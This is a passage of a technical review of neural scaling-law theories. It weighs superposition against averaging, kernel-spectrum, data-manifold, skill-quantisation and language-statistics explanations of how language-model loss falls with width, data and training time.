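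Liu and colleagues answer by splitting the size-dependent loss into a width part and a depth part. A designer with a fixed number of parameters will choose the shape with the lowest loss, and at that shape the two parts should be balanced. If the width part falls as 1/m across models built this way, the depth part and their sum should fall at a similar rate.

A short calculation supports this reply. Suppose the two parts are A/m^a and B/ℓ^b. For a fixed value of ℓm², the total is smallest when

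a·A/m^a = 2b·B/ℓ^b

The two parts then keep a fixed ratio as the model grows, so their sum is proportional to 1/m^a whatever the value of b. In a family of perfectly shaped models, a fit on width alone would therefore recover the true width exponent.

If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, real model families do not have the best shape. The best ratio of width to depth would then be constant, so the parameter count N would grow as the width m cubed, but in real families it grows as m^2.52. Liu and Gore later fitted separate terms for width and depth, but they consider the Pythia evidence for these terms less conclusive because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

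### Other explanations of an inverse relation

In their review, Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not show what causes it. The match is a reason to test whether interference predicts changes in the loss, but it cannot replace that test.

The best-known alternative is the averaging of random errors mentioned earlier. If m neurons estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², the average of their estimates has an expected squared error of σ²/m, so doubling the number of neurons halves this error even if no features overlap.

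*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) calls one version of this variance-limited scaling. It considers a fixed data set and lets the network grow without limit. A network of finite width differs from the infinitely wide one by random fluctuations that average out, and the loss they cause falls as 1/m. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Law* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same relation by assuming that parameters perform the same task independently, each with some noise. Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote both this paper and the superposition paper.

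Liu and colleagues reply, as they do for the toy model, that averaging requires more neurons than the task needs, while language models have too few dimensions for their tokens. Language models are also far from the limit in which the data set stays fixed while the network grows endlessly. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

This reply makes superposition the more natural explanation, but it does not rule out averaging. A network with too few dimensions overall can still use several neurons for its most common tasks. Liu and Gore themselves attribute the loss from limited depth to averaging over layers that do similar work. If transformer layers duplicate that much work, neurons could duplicate some as well.

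Theories that derive the exponent from the data might also explain it. In weak superposition, for example, a frequency exponent of 2 also gives a width exponent of 1, although token frequencies fall off much more slowly than that.

### Model shape and gradient superposition

The byte-level models of Sun and colleagues come from a larger study of how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between width and depth. The study covers 152 model shapes at twelve parameter budgets, from 0.3 million to 50 million. The inverse relation between width and error motivated the study, but it is not enough to determine when widening a model is worth the layers that must be removed to stay within the budget.

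Sun and colleagues wanted to measure overlap across the whole network, not just in one matrix. For each input, they take the matrix J, whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input coordinate. They average JᵀJ over many inputs, then take the square root of the sum of the averaged matrix's squared entries. The result, F, is large when small changes in the input change the outputs a lot, and when different changes in the input have similar effects on the outputs. They call this shared response "gradient superposition". In the toy model, it depends directly on the overlaps between the rows of W.

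At each of the five budgets of 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower loss also tended to have a lower F, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.97. The relation was weaker in smaller models and slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters. It was also weaker among the best shapes. For example, at 20 million parameters, the model with the lowest validation loss had 24 layers, while the one with the lowest F had 12.

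In these results, a good shape and a low sensitivity go together in small models once the budget is large enough, but this does not establish that less overlap between features causes the lower loss. F combines the strength of the responses with their overlap and does not count features. Sun and colleagues prove a link between F and error only for a simple linear regression, where fitting noise increases both, and present that link as an interpretation of the language models.

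The paper's toy experiment shows how F can be misleading. A predictor that always output the average of the training data had an F of zero because it ignored the input, yet its loss was slightly lower than the trained network's (0.9924 against 0.9932).

The study does not settle the width exponent either. Sun and colleagues fitted the loss with separate power laws for width and depth and got exponents of 0.49 and 0.27. In their fit, the irreducible loss came out as zero, the lowest value they allowed, although the true value for text is above zero. Underestimating it makes the fitted exponents too small, so 0.49 is poor evidence against an exponent of 1.

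At 50 million parameters, the best model had 40 layers and a width of 332, although the same number of parameters would have allowed 4 layers and a width of 1,060. In these models, extra layers helped more than the reduction in overlap expected from a threefold increase in width.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Training models that differ only in width, with the same depth and data, would isolate the effect of width from that of depth. But superposition and averaging both predict a loss proportional to 1/m, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the overlap between features while keeping the number of neurons fixed.

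One way to test whether interference in the head sets the width term would be to insert a narrow step of r dimensions between the last layer and the head. Halving r would roughly double the average squared overlap between tokens without removing neurons from any layer. If interference in the head sets the width term, the loss should rise about as much as if the whole model were half as wide, but it should change much less if the term comes from averaging over neurons. A small change would be evidence against superposition in the head, though crowding inside the layers could still matter.

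A more direct test would be to train models on artificial text with a known number of features. Researchers could widen the model until it had as many dimensions as features, so that every feature could have a direction at right angles to the rest. The error from overlap should then disappear, while an error from averaging should continue to fall as 1/m. The text would need to be simple enough that researchers could count its features, but complex enough that a transformer trained on it would behave like a language model.

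## Whether learning better features changes the exponent

According to the superposition account, better training data or better learned features can lower the coefficient of the width term, but its exponent stays near 1. Most other theories of scaling imply that the exponent can change, because it comes from a power law in the data. The toy model's width exponent also depends on the data when the model drops rare features, in which case it is α − 1.

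### Exponents set by a spectrum

The simplest of these theories describe networks whose features stay fixed. Under some settings, a very wide network's random initial features barely change, and training only adjusts the weight given to each one. During this process, called lazy training, the network acts like a kernel method, a statistical technique that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity.

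The function that the network has to learn splits into independent patterns, or modes. Mode k has a strength λ_k, and training on squared error shrinks the error in that mode roughly as e^(−λ_k t) over t steps. Suppose that two quantities follow power laws:

λ_k ∝ 1/k^κ

part of the target beyond mode k ∝ 1/k^(κs)

The exponent κ describes how quickly the modes weaken, and s describes how hard the task is, with a smaller s meaning a harder task.

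After t steps, the network has learned the first t^(1/κ) modes, those with λ_k above about 1/t. The loss from the rest is proportional to 1/t^s. A network with N parameters can learn only about N modes however long it trains, so its remaining loss is proportional to 1/N^(κs) as long as s is below 2. With κ = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 for training time and 0.75 for model size.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* calls this kind of scaling resolution-limited, as opposed to the variance-limited scaling that comes from averaging. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add that nonlinear random features extend the power law in the data, which produces a power law in the loss. Performance levels off where the data's power law ends.

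In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu accepts this reasoning for linear models trained on squared error but argues that it does not apply to language models. A linear model with N parameters learns the first N modes and drops the others, so it has no superposition. Liu compares the linear model to a basket that holds a limited number of bricks, and a language model to a bottle of compressed gases.

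Networks that learn their features can still inherit a power law from the data or the target. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu et al., 2025) analyses two types of two-layer network that learn features. If the target's components shrink as 1/i^g, the loss with D noisy training examples falls as 1/D^(1 − 1/(2g)) until the network starts to fit the noise. The exponent is 0.5 for g = 1 and 0.75 for g = 2. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) reaches a similar result for networks that learn their features in sudden steps. These steps can add up to any steadily falling curve, and they produce a power law when the correlations in the data follow one.

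### Dividing up the data manifold

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the exponent from the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. An image has thousands of pixels, but the variations that matter for a task may lie on a surface of much lower dimension d, called the data manifold.

Suppose a network cuts this surface into N cells and fits a linear function in each. The sides of the cells then have a length proportional to 1/N^(1/d). A linear function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of that length, so the squared error is proportional to its fourth power:

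L ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because it also grows as the square of the error when errors are small. Halving the side length takes 2^d times as many parameters.

On this account, better features could raise the exponent. If a network needed only 8 dimensions to represent its data instead of 12, its exponent would be 0.5 instead of 0.33. Sharma and Kaplan expect the best architectures to be those that need the fewest dimensions. They also think this number depends mostly on the data and the task, which would explain why transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, have similar exponents.

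The formula worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks. For language models, the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, in which 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, but it leaves the actual value unexplained.

The mismatch is probably larger than it looks, because the exponent of 0.076 came from a fit that left out the irreducible loss. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would imply only about 12 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that transformers may superimpose several manifolds in the same activations, which would make the measured dimension higher than the true one. If so, superposition would make the test unreliable.

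### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, each of which the model has either learned or not. If skill k is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^α and the model learns the most common skills first, the loss after n skills is proportional to 1/n^(α−1). This is the weak-superposition calculation with skills in place of features.

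If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size exponent is α − 1. Michaud and colleagues derive the data exponent by assuming that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. In D examples, skill k appears about D/k^α times, so the model learns about D^(1/α) skills. The data exponent is therefore (α − 1)/α.

They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for network size and 0.29 for data.

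The evidence from language is weaker. Some tokens become predictable abruptly at a certain model size, but most improve at several sizes, so each of these would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues also extracted skills from a language model and tentatively matched their frequencies to a size exponent of 0.083, which came from a fit to six Pythia models that did not include an irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted these models with an irreducible loss and got an exponent nearly twice as large.

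The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the data exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a variant in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n, which makes the two exponents equal. In both versions, the data exponent is zero at α = 1, the value measured for tokens.

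More efficient features would not raise the exponent here. Halving the parameters each skill takes would have the same effect as doubling N at every size, which changes only the coefficient. Changing the mix of training data could raise the exponent by changing how often each skill is useful.

### When feature learning raises the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) addresses the question most directly. It extends the fixed-feature theory above by letting the features change during training. A parameter γ sets how fast the features change, and γ = 0 is lazy training.

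The outcome depends on whether s is above or below 1. To reproduce the target from its initial features, the network has to give each feature a certain weight. The sum of the squared weights is finite if s is above 1 and infinite if s is below 1. Bordelon and colleagues call tasks with s above 1 easy and those with s below 1 hard.

In the model, the features change in proportion to the weights placed on them. On an easy task, the weights and features both settle, which speeds up learning by a constant factor at most. On a hard task, both keep growing, and the network learns every mode faster and faster.

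The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Suppose the loss falls as 1/t^χ. Bordelon and colleagues find that the features then speed up learning by a factor proportional to t^(1−χ), so t steps do the work of t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. Putting this into the fixed-feature formula gives

χ = s(2 − χ), so χ = 2s/(1 + s)

For s below 1, this exponent is larger than s and approaches 2s for the hardest tasks. For s above 1, the speed-up factor would shrink over time, so the exponent stays at s.

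The table gives the exponents for κ = 1.5. Compute here is the number of parameters times the number of steps, split optimally between the two.

| s | Time exponent, fixed features | Time exponent, learned features | Size exponent, either case | Compute exponent, fixed features | Compute exponent, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
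| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At s = 0.2, halving the time-dependent loss takes 32 times as many steps with fixed features but only 8 times as many with learned ones. The size exponent does not change in any row.

That last result follows largely from how Bordelon and colleagues built the model. They restrict the learned features to combinations of the network's N initial features. Without this restriction, even a network with N = 1 could fit the target perfectly, so there would be no scaling with size to study. A real network can learn features that are not combinations of its initial ones, so we cannot conclude from the model that feature learning does not change the size exponent.

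To test the time exponent, Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks on target functions built from waves of increasing frequency. Both the target function and the network's activation function affect s. If the wave of frequency k has height 1/k, a network using ReLU has s = 0.5 and a predicted time exponent of 0.67. Squaring the ReLU's output lowers s to 0.25 and the predicted exponent to 0.4. The measured curves followed the predictions closely, so an architectural choice changed the exponent in these networks.

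The theory also predicted the time exponent for a million images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small computer-generated images, the loss matched the prediction at first but then fell faster. Real networks can therefore gain more from feature learning than this model predicts.

Bordelon and colleagues point out that real data sets usually fall on the hard side, where feature learning helps. But the improvement is relative to lazy training. Language models already learn features, so their measured exponents should already include any such gain. Once γ is above zero, learning features faster makes the better exponent appear sooner and lowers the coefficient, but it does not raise the exponent further. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while developers train language models on cross-entropy with adaptive optimisers.

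### Exponents from the statistics of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts an exponent for language models from measurements of text. The theory covers the loss from limited data, in models large enough and trained long enough that nothing else limits them.

It uses two properties of the text. The first is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. The uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, H_n, approaches its final value as 1/n^γ (this γ is unrelated to the speed of feature learning). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. For tokens n apart, it falls as 1/n^β.

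A model can only use a correlation that stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√D, so the longest usable distance n* satisfies

1/n*^β = 1/√D, so n* = D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is proportional to 1/n*^γ:

L − L0 ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
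|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short machine-written stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes 20% of the loss above the floor.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not count all the possible contexts, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

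They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on different amounts of each text. The losses fell with slopes close to the predictions. In a stricter test, they plotted a separate loss curve for each context length, and the curves nearly coincided after rescaling by the measured γ and β. These results strongly support the mechanism at small scale, but the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models have context windows of more than 100,000.

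The theory predicts that deep networks that quickly learn to use short contexts should share the same exponent but have different coefficients. Shallow networks and kernel methods should scale worse because they learn too slowly within the usable context. A better exponent may also be possible, since convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, have outperformed transformers on artificial hierarchical data. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that this may not hold for natural language.

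### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires a power law in the data. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated sequences by walking randomly along the links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the transitions between them followed a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For the model-size curves, the squared error of a power-law fit was about a seventh that of an exponential fit.

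This result counts against any theory in which the loss follows a power law only if the data does. It fits superposition, which produces a power law in the loss for many different frequency distributions, but it does not show that superposition is the cause.

An experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed exponent. They trained two-layer transformers on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text came from a table of which token follows which. More complex text came from language models with one or two layers, and the last set was real web text.

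| Training text | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Table of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

All four sets used the same 50,257-token vocabulary, so a difference in how parameters were counted cannot explain why the size exponent halved.

These exponents describe how loss falls with parameter count, while superposition predicts how it falls with width, m. In a two-layer model with this vocabulary, the embedding matrix holds most of the parameters until the width reaches about 2,000. Over the study's widths, from 128 to 4,096, the parameter count grows roughly as m^1.1 at the narrow end and m^1.7 at the wide end. A size exponent of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a width exponent between about 0.5 and 0.8, below the value of 1 that superposition predicts.

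A defender of the fixed exponent could reply that these models had not finished training. Each size exponent comes from models that all saw the same amount of text once, and larger models may simply have learned more in the same number of steps. Barkeshli and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that small models often fall short because training fails to find a good solution, even though one exists. They also found that the exponents were sensitive to the range of model sizes included in the fit.

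The models in the table used maximal update parameterisation, a way of setting initial weights and learning rates so that features keep changing by a similar amount as a network gets wider. With standard settings, the size exponent on web text was only 0.35. This could mean that the way a language model learns its features affects its size exponent. But those runs also used longer contexts and larger batches, and their data exponent was higher, at 0.51. Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

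### Early and late training

For data and training time, the rival theories predict different exponents. The theory based on language statistics predicts an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts one-third for training time, which is also the data exponent when a model sees each piece of text once.

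Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the softmax function is only weakly nonlinear and the model behaves much like the linear models whose exponents come from the data. Later, the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the softmax becomes strongly nonlinear, and the exponent settles at one-third regardless of the data.

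Some evidence supports the later stage. In a small model of the language-model head, Liu and colleagues found an exponent of one-third when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs, and it stayed at one-third when they gave the data a power-law structure. When the probabilities were spread out, the loss fell almost exponentially. The Pythia models followed the one-third law in the later part of training but not in the earliest part. The Olmo family gave similar results.

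The evidence for the early stage is much weaker. The Pythia curves depart from one-third early in training, but nobody has shown that they follow the exponent implied by the statistics of their training text. The models that Cagnetta and colleagues studied were not early in training either. They trained each model separately on a limited amount of text, with enough computing power to make full use of it. Their exponent applies when data is the limit, and the one-third law applies when the number of training steps is, so both could hold in the same model at the same time.

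Part of the gap may also come from how the papers treat the irreducible loss. In their main comparisons, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the total loss without subtracting the irreducible part, which makes the exponent look smaller. Barkeshli and colleagues accounted for the irreducible part and got data exponents between 0.4 and 0.5 on web text, even with two-layer models trained at small scale.

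To test the proposal, researchers could train models on several texts with different values of γ/(2β) and save checkpoints throughout training. If the proposal is right, the exponents should differ between texts at first, then converge on one-third as the models' predictions sharpen. Even a clear result would not settle whether the width exponent can change, because the proposal concerns only data and training time.

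### What each view predicts

| Theory | Different training data | Better learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Size and time exponents change | Features cannot improve during training |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Size and time exponents change | Time exponent rises on hard tasks, compared with fixed features |
| Data manifold | Size exponent changes with d | Size exponent rises if d falls |
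| Separate skills | Size and data exponents change with skill frequencies | Coefficient falls |
| Language statistics | Data exponent changes with γ and β | Coefficient falls, unless a new kind of architecture learns long contexts from less data |
| Strong superposition | Coefficient changes, and the width exponent stays near 1 unless frequencies are very skewed | Coefficient changes |

Only the manifold account clearly predicts that better features would raise the size exponent, and the exponent it predicts fits language models worst. There is stronger evidence that different data would change the exponent, because Barkeshli and colleagues observed this in transformers. Their most complex text had the lower exponent, though, and a developer cannot simplify natural language to a table of token pairs without losing what the model is supposed to learn.

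## Whether the width exponent can exceed one

Liu and colleagues conclude that, for natural language, the width exponent cannot be larger than 1 and the loss cannot fall faster than any power law. They think either may be possible for specialised tasks in which a few features are far more frequent than the rest. With an exponent of 2, a developer could halve the width term by making the model 1.4 times as wide, instead of the doubling needed with an exponent of 1.

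### The argument for a limit

Their reasoning about language comes down to four claims:

1. A language model has far more features than dimensions.
2. The average squared overlap between that many directions cannot fall faster than 1/m.
3. The loss is proportional to the average squared overlap.
4. Feature frequencies are even enough that all features matter to the loss.

The claim about overlap follows from the Welch bound and is the safest of the four, as long as features far outnumber dimensions. The bound is nearly proportional to (n − m)/m, which falls with a slope of n/(n − m) on logarithmic axes. With 50,000 features, the exponent would be 1.02 at a width of 1,000 and 1.25 at a width of 10,000. The exponent can therefore rise above 1 as a model runs out of features to separate, but by then the relationship is ceasing to be a power law.

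The bound limits how low the overlap can be at each width, but over a short range the overlap can fall faster than the bound does. A network that packed its features badly when narrow and well when wide would show an exponent above 1 until it reached the bound. This is unlikely in the toy models, because when Guo and colleagues forced all rows to have the same length, the trained directions reached the bound in every setting they tested.

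In the same experiments, loss deviated slightly from being proportional to squared overlap. Only positive interference gets through the ReLU, and the trained networks made large positive readings rarer than they would be under a bell curve. This made the loss slightly lower than predicted without changing the average squared overlap. The advantage disappears as the ratio of dimensions to features approaches zero, so it cannot raise the exponent in a model with far more features than dimensions.

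The claim about even frequencies is weaker. The link between loss and overlap also depends on the assumptions that features appear independently and that the network reads each feature in a single step.

### When a few features dominate

Suppose feature i has frequency c/i^α, with α above 1. An equiangular tight frame in m dimensions holds at most about m²/2 vectors. Liu and colleagues conjecture an extreme arrangement in which the m²/2 most frequent features form such a frame and the rest squeeze into a small range of directions. The rare features then hardly disturb the frequent ones, but they overlap heavily with one another. In the worst case, the error on a rare feature does not shrink as the network widens, so the loss from all of them is proportional to how often they appear:

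Σ_{i>m²/2} c/i^α ≈ c/(α − 1) × 1/(m²/2)^(α−1) ∝ 1/m^(2(α−1))

This is the weak-superposition calculation with the cut-off at m²/2 instead of m, which doubles the exponent. If the rare features dominate the loss, the width exponent is 2(α − 1). It reaches 1 at α = 1.5 and 2 at α = 2, where doubling the width moves the cut-off four times as far down the list and quarters the loss.

In the small toy networks, the measured exponent stayed near 1 for moderate α and came close to 2(α − 1) for large α. The table uses the larger of these two values. It also shows how skewed the frequencies are in a list of 50,000 features.

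| α | Share of all appearances from the ten most frequent features | Width exponent under the rule | Width term left after doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.75 | 88% | 1.5 | 35% |
| 2 | 94% | 2 | 25% |

Tokens in natural language belong in the first row. Liu and colleagues do not name a task that would belong in the last row. Machine-generated log files might belong there if a few messages made up nearly all the entries. Features inside a model's layers might belong further down the table than tokens if their frequencies fell as steeply as their importance seems to, based on the neuron-matching results of Dravid and colleagues.

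The rule fits the measurements better than the conjecture explains them. Even in an equiangular frame, the frequent features interfere with one another, and the loss from this falls as 1/m. The total is therefore

A/m + B/m^(2(α−1))

where A and B are constants. In a sum of two power laws, the term with the smaller exponent dominates once the width is large enough. For α above 1.5 that term is A/m, so the exponent should return to 1 as the network widens. For α below 1.5 it is the term for rare features, which would push the exponent below 1 if there were always more features to crowd together. The rule takes the larger exponent, while the sum eventually gives the smaller one.

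Liu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the frequent features contribute almost nothing to the loss, but the sizes of the two terms make that hard to accept. With 1,000 features, α = 2 and a width of 20, the cut-off is at feature 200. The other 800 features make up only 0.24% of all appearances, and ignoring them would add about 0.003 to the network's loss. Interference among the frequent features would add about 0.05 if its contribution is roughly 1/m.

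Their repeat of the experiment at widths from 50 to 150 supports the same conclusion. No feature had to be crowded out at those widths, yet for α above 1.5 the exponent was still between 1 and 2(α − 1). At least part of the steeper fall must therefore come from the features that have enough room.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the overlaps of frequent features may shrink faster than the average. The average overlap across all pairs of features fell as 1/m even at large α, but the loss weights frequent features more heavily, so it can fall faster than the average. They consider their two-group picture oversimplified and say that only a full solution of the toy model would show how the exponent depends on α. For now, the formula 2(α − 1) for the exponent is a conjecture matched to experiments.

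### How frequent features get more room

Guo and colleagues gave each feature a score h_i between 0 and 1, which acts as the number of dimensions it occupies. The scores add up to m. A feature scores 1 only if its direction is at right angles to all the others. The squared overlaps of feature i with all the other features add up to about 1/h_i, so doubling a feature's score roughly halves its interference.

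With 10,000 equally frequent features in 1,000 dimensions, each feature has a score of 0.1. If the frequencies differ, the network does better by giving frequent features more room and rare ones less, because interference with a frequent feature causes errors on more inputs. For small differences in frequency, Guo and colleagues calculated that a more frequent feature should have a higher score, a shorter row and a bias closer to zero, since it needs less protection from interference.

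They tested this at α = 0.2, where the most frequent of 10,000 features appears about five times as often as the average one. The calculation correctly predicted the direction of all three changes at every width tested, but it overestimated their size.

Unequal shares do not by themselves change the exponent. Suppose that the loss from feature i is proportional to p_i/h_i, which simplifies their formula and extends it to stronger skews than it was meant for. The total loss is smallest when h_i is proportional to the square root of p_i, and it is then proportional to

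(Σ √p_i)² / m

For 50,000 features with α = 1, this is about 35% of the loss with equal shares. The coefficient is smaller, but the loss still falls as 1/m because each feature keeps the same fraction of the available dimensions as the network widens.

This stops working when the most frequent feature reaches a score of 1, since no feature can use more than one dimension. Any further width goes to the other features, and the loss can fall faster than 1/m. By this rough calculation, with 1,000 features, the most frequent one reaches the limit at a width of 62 for α = 1, 19 for α = 1.5 and 7.5 for α = 2. Liu and colleagues' small networks had widths from 10 to 100, so the limit applied at every width for α = 2, but only at widths of 62 or more for α = 1. This could explain why their exponents rose only when the frequencies were very skewed, but the calculation is too crude to predict the size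 of the rise.

Liu and colleagues found that frequent features had longer rows than rare ones, while Guo and colleagues found that they had shorter rows. Guo and colleagues trained their networks without the rule that pulled rows towards length 1 in the other study. When they tested α = 2, row lengths changed gradually from frequent to rare features without forming two groups, which is another reason not to take the division at m²/2 literally.

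### Correlated and curved features

The toy models let each feature appear independently, but features in real text are correlated. A passage about courts is more likely than average to mention judges, and less likely to mention recipes. Shi and colleagues explain in their review that correlation can help or harm. Two features that rarely appear together can share opposite directions with little added error. Features that often appear together may need to be kept apart, or may point in similar directions so that each helps the network reconstruct the other. They cite experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features formed clusters and rings similar to those found in language models.

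Guo and colleagues tested features that were all equally correlated with one another. In their main example, the average number of active features stayed at 20, but the variance of that number rose from about 20 for independent features to as much as 200. Once the network was wide enough to represent every feature, the loss increased with the variance, at first roughly linearly.

Each active feature receives interference from all the others, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number present. If half the inputs have 10 active features and half have 30, the average square is 500, compared with 400 when every input has 20, so the loss is about 25% higher at every width. In their approximation, this kind of correlation changes only the coefficient. The loss still falls as 1/m whatever the distribution of the number of active features, as long as features far outnumber dimensions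 and dimensions far outnumber active features.

More structured correlations could change the exponent. At the extreme, if all features always appear together at fixed strengths, a network with one dimension can recover every input. In less extreme cases, principal component analysis can divide the features' joint variation into independent patterns and rank them by strength. A network with m dimensions can store the m strongest patterns at right angles and ignore the rest. If pattern k has strength proportional to 1/k^κ, the width exponent is κ − 1, as for dropped features in weak superposition. The exponent is therefore above 1 if κ is above 2. For independent features, the patterns are the features themselves, so κ equals α. Correlation can make κ larger, because a few patterns can account for many features of similar frequency. The Welch bound still holds, but overlap between features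 that vary together is no longer random noise.

Measurements on language models have not shown a width exponent above one. The models were trained on real text, with all its correlations, and their estimated exponents were about 0.9 or lower.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies the overall arrangement of features instead of one pair at a time. It proves that when a toy model uses all its capacity, its features separate into groups. Each group forms a tight frame within its own subspace, and the subspaces are at right angles to each other. This classification covers the opposite pairs, polygons and other shapes from earlier toy-model studies.

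This geometry is compatible with an exponent of 1. If a group of q features occupies d dimensions, the average squared overlap within it is (q − d)/(d(q − 1)), or about 1/d when q is much larger than d. If each group keeps the same share of the dimensions as the width m grows, overlap falls as 1/m in every group. The exponent could change only if the groups changed with width, for example if frequent features moved into smaller groups in wider models.

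Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves, and that some concepts take up several dimensions. For instance, a model might represent the time of year as a circle, which needs a plane instead of a line. A random direction in m dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/m with a line and 2/m with a plane, since each dimension of the plane adds 1/m. For a d-dimensional feature, this average is d/m. Such features therefore raise the coefficient without changing the exponent, provided d does not grow with the width.

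### One-step and iterative readout

The toy model reads each feature in one step, without using the information it has about the other features, which would let it remove their interference.

Suppose that two features with an overlap of 0.03 have strengths of 1.5 and 0.5. Their dot products with the hidden vector are

1.5 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.515

0.5 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.545

A one-step readout has to treat the extra 0.015 and 0.045 as noise. A decoder that had identified the two active features could solve the two equations and recover both strengths exactly. The overlap would then cause no error, however narrow the model, as long as the decoder could still identify the active features.

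Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses this principle. Its basis pursuit method picks the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the hidden vector. Shi and colleagues explain that this method exactly recovers every list with at most k active features out of n if the width is at least a constant times k log(n/k) and the directions are suitable. For 20 active features out of 50,000, k log(n/k) is about 156.

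A single linear map needs more width. A width m proportional to k² log(n)/ε² is enough to keep every reading within ε of the correct value, and for a fixed ε almost that much is necessary. Solving for ε² gives a guaranteed squared error proportional to k² log(n)/m, which is again inversely proportional to width.

With an iterative decoder, the loss might not follow a power law. Suppose inputs have 20 independent active features on average, and the decoder succeeds whenever the number of active features is within some limit. With a limit of 30, about 1.3% of inputs exceed it. If doubling the width raised the limit to 60, fewer than one in a trillion would. The loss would fall much faster than any power law, because the only remaining errors would come from inputs with unusually many active features.

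The hidden vector can hold more than enough information to specify the active features. If each of 1,000 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector can hold 8,000 bits. Identifying which 20 of 50,000 features are active takes about 250 bits, which leaves nearly 400 bits to record the strength of each. The inverse relation between loss and width therefore comes from reading the features out in one step, not from a lack of storage.

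Even a one-step readout can often tell which features are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a small negative bias lets it identify features that are either on or off. Guo and colleagues note that the width at which a single thresholding step starts to fail has the same form, k log(n/k), as the compressed-sensing limit. A decoder that rounded each reading to 0 or 1 would then make almost no errors on features that are either on or off, but features of varying strength would require a second step to solve for the strengths.

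A more accurate readout can have a smaller exponent. Shi and colleagues compare two linear readouts of evenly spread directions, assuming the features are independent, have equal variance and are not sparse. The first reads each feature along the same direction that stores it, as the toy model does before its bias and ReLU, and the second is the best possible linear readout. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared error per feature is 49 times the feature's variance for the first and 0.98 times for the second. Doubling the width cuts these to 24 and 0.96. The first readout's error falls roughly as 1/width, much faster than the second's, but it is far larger at both widths.

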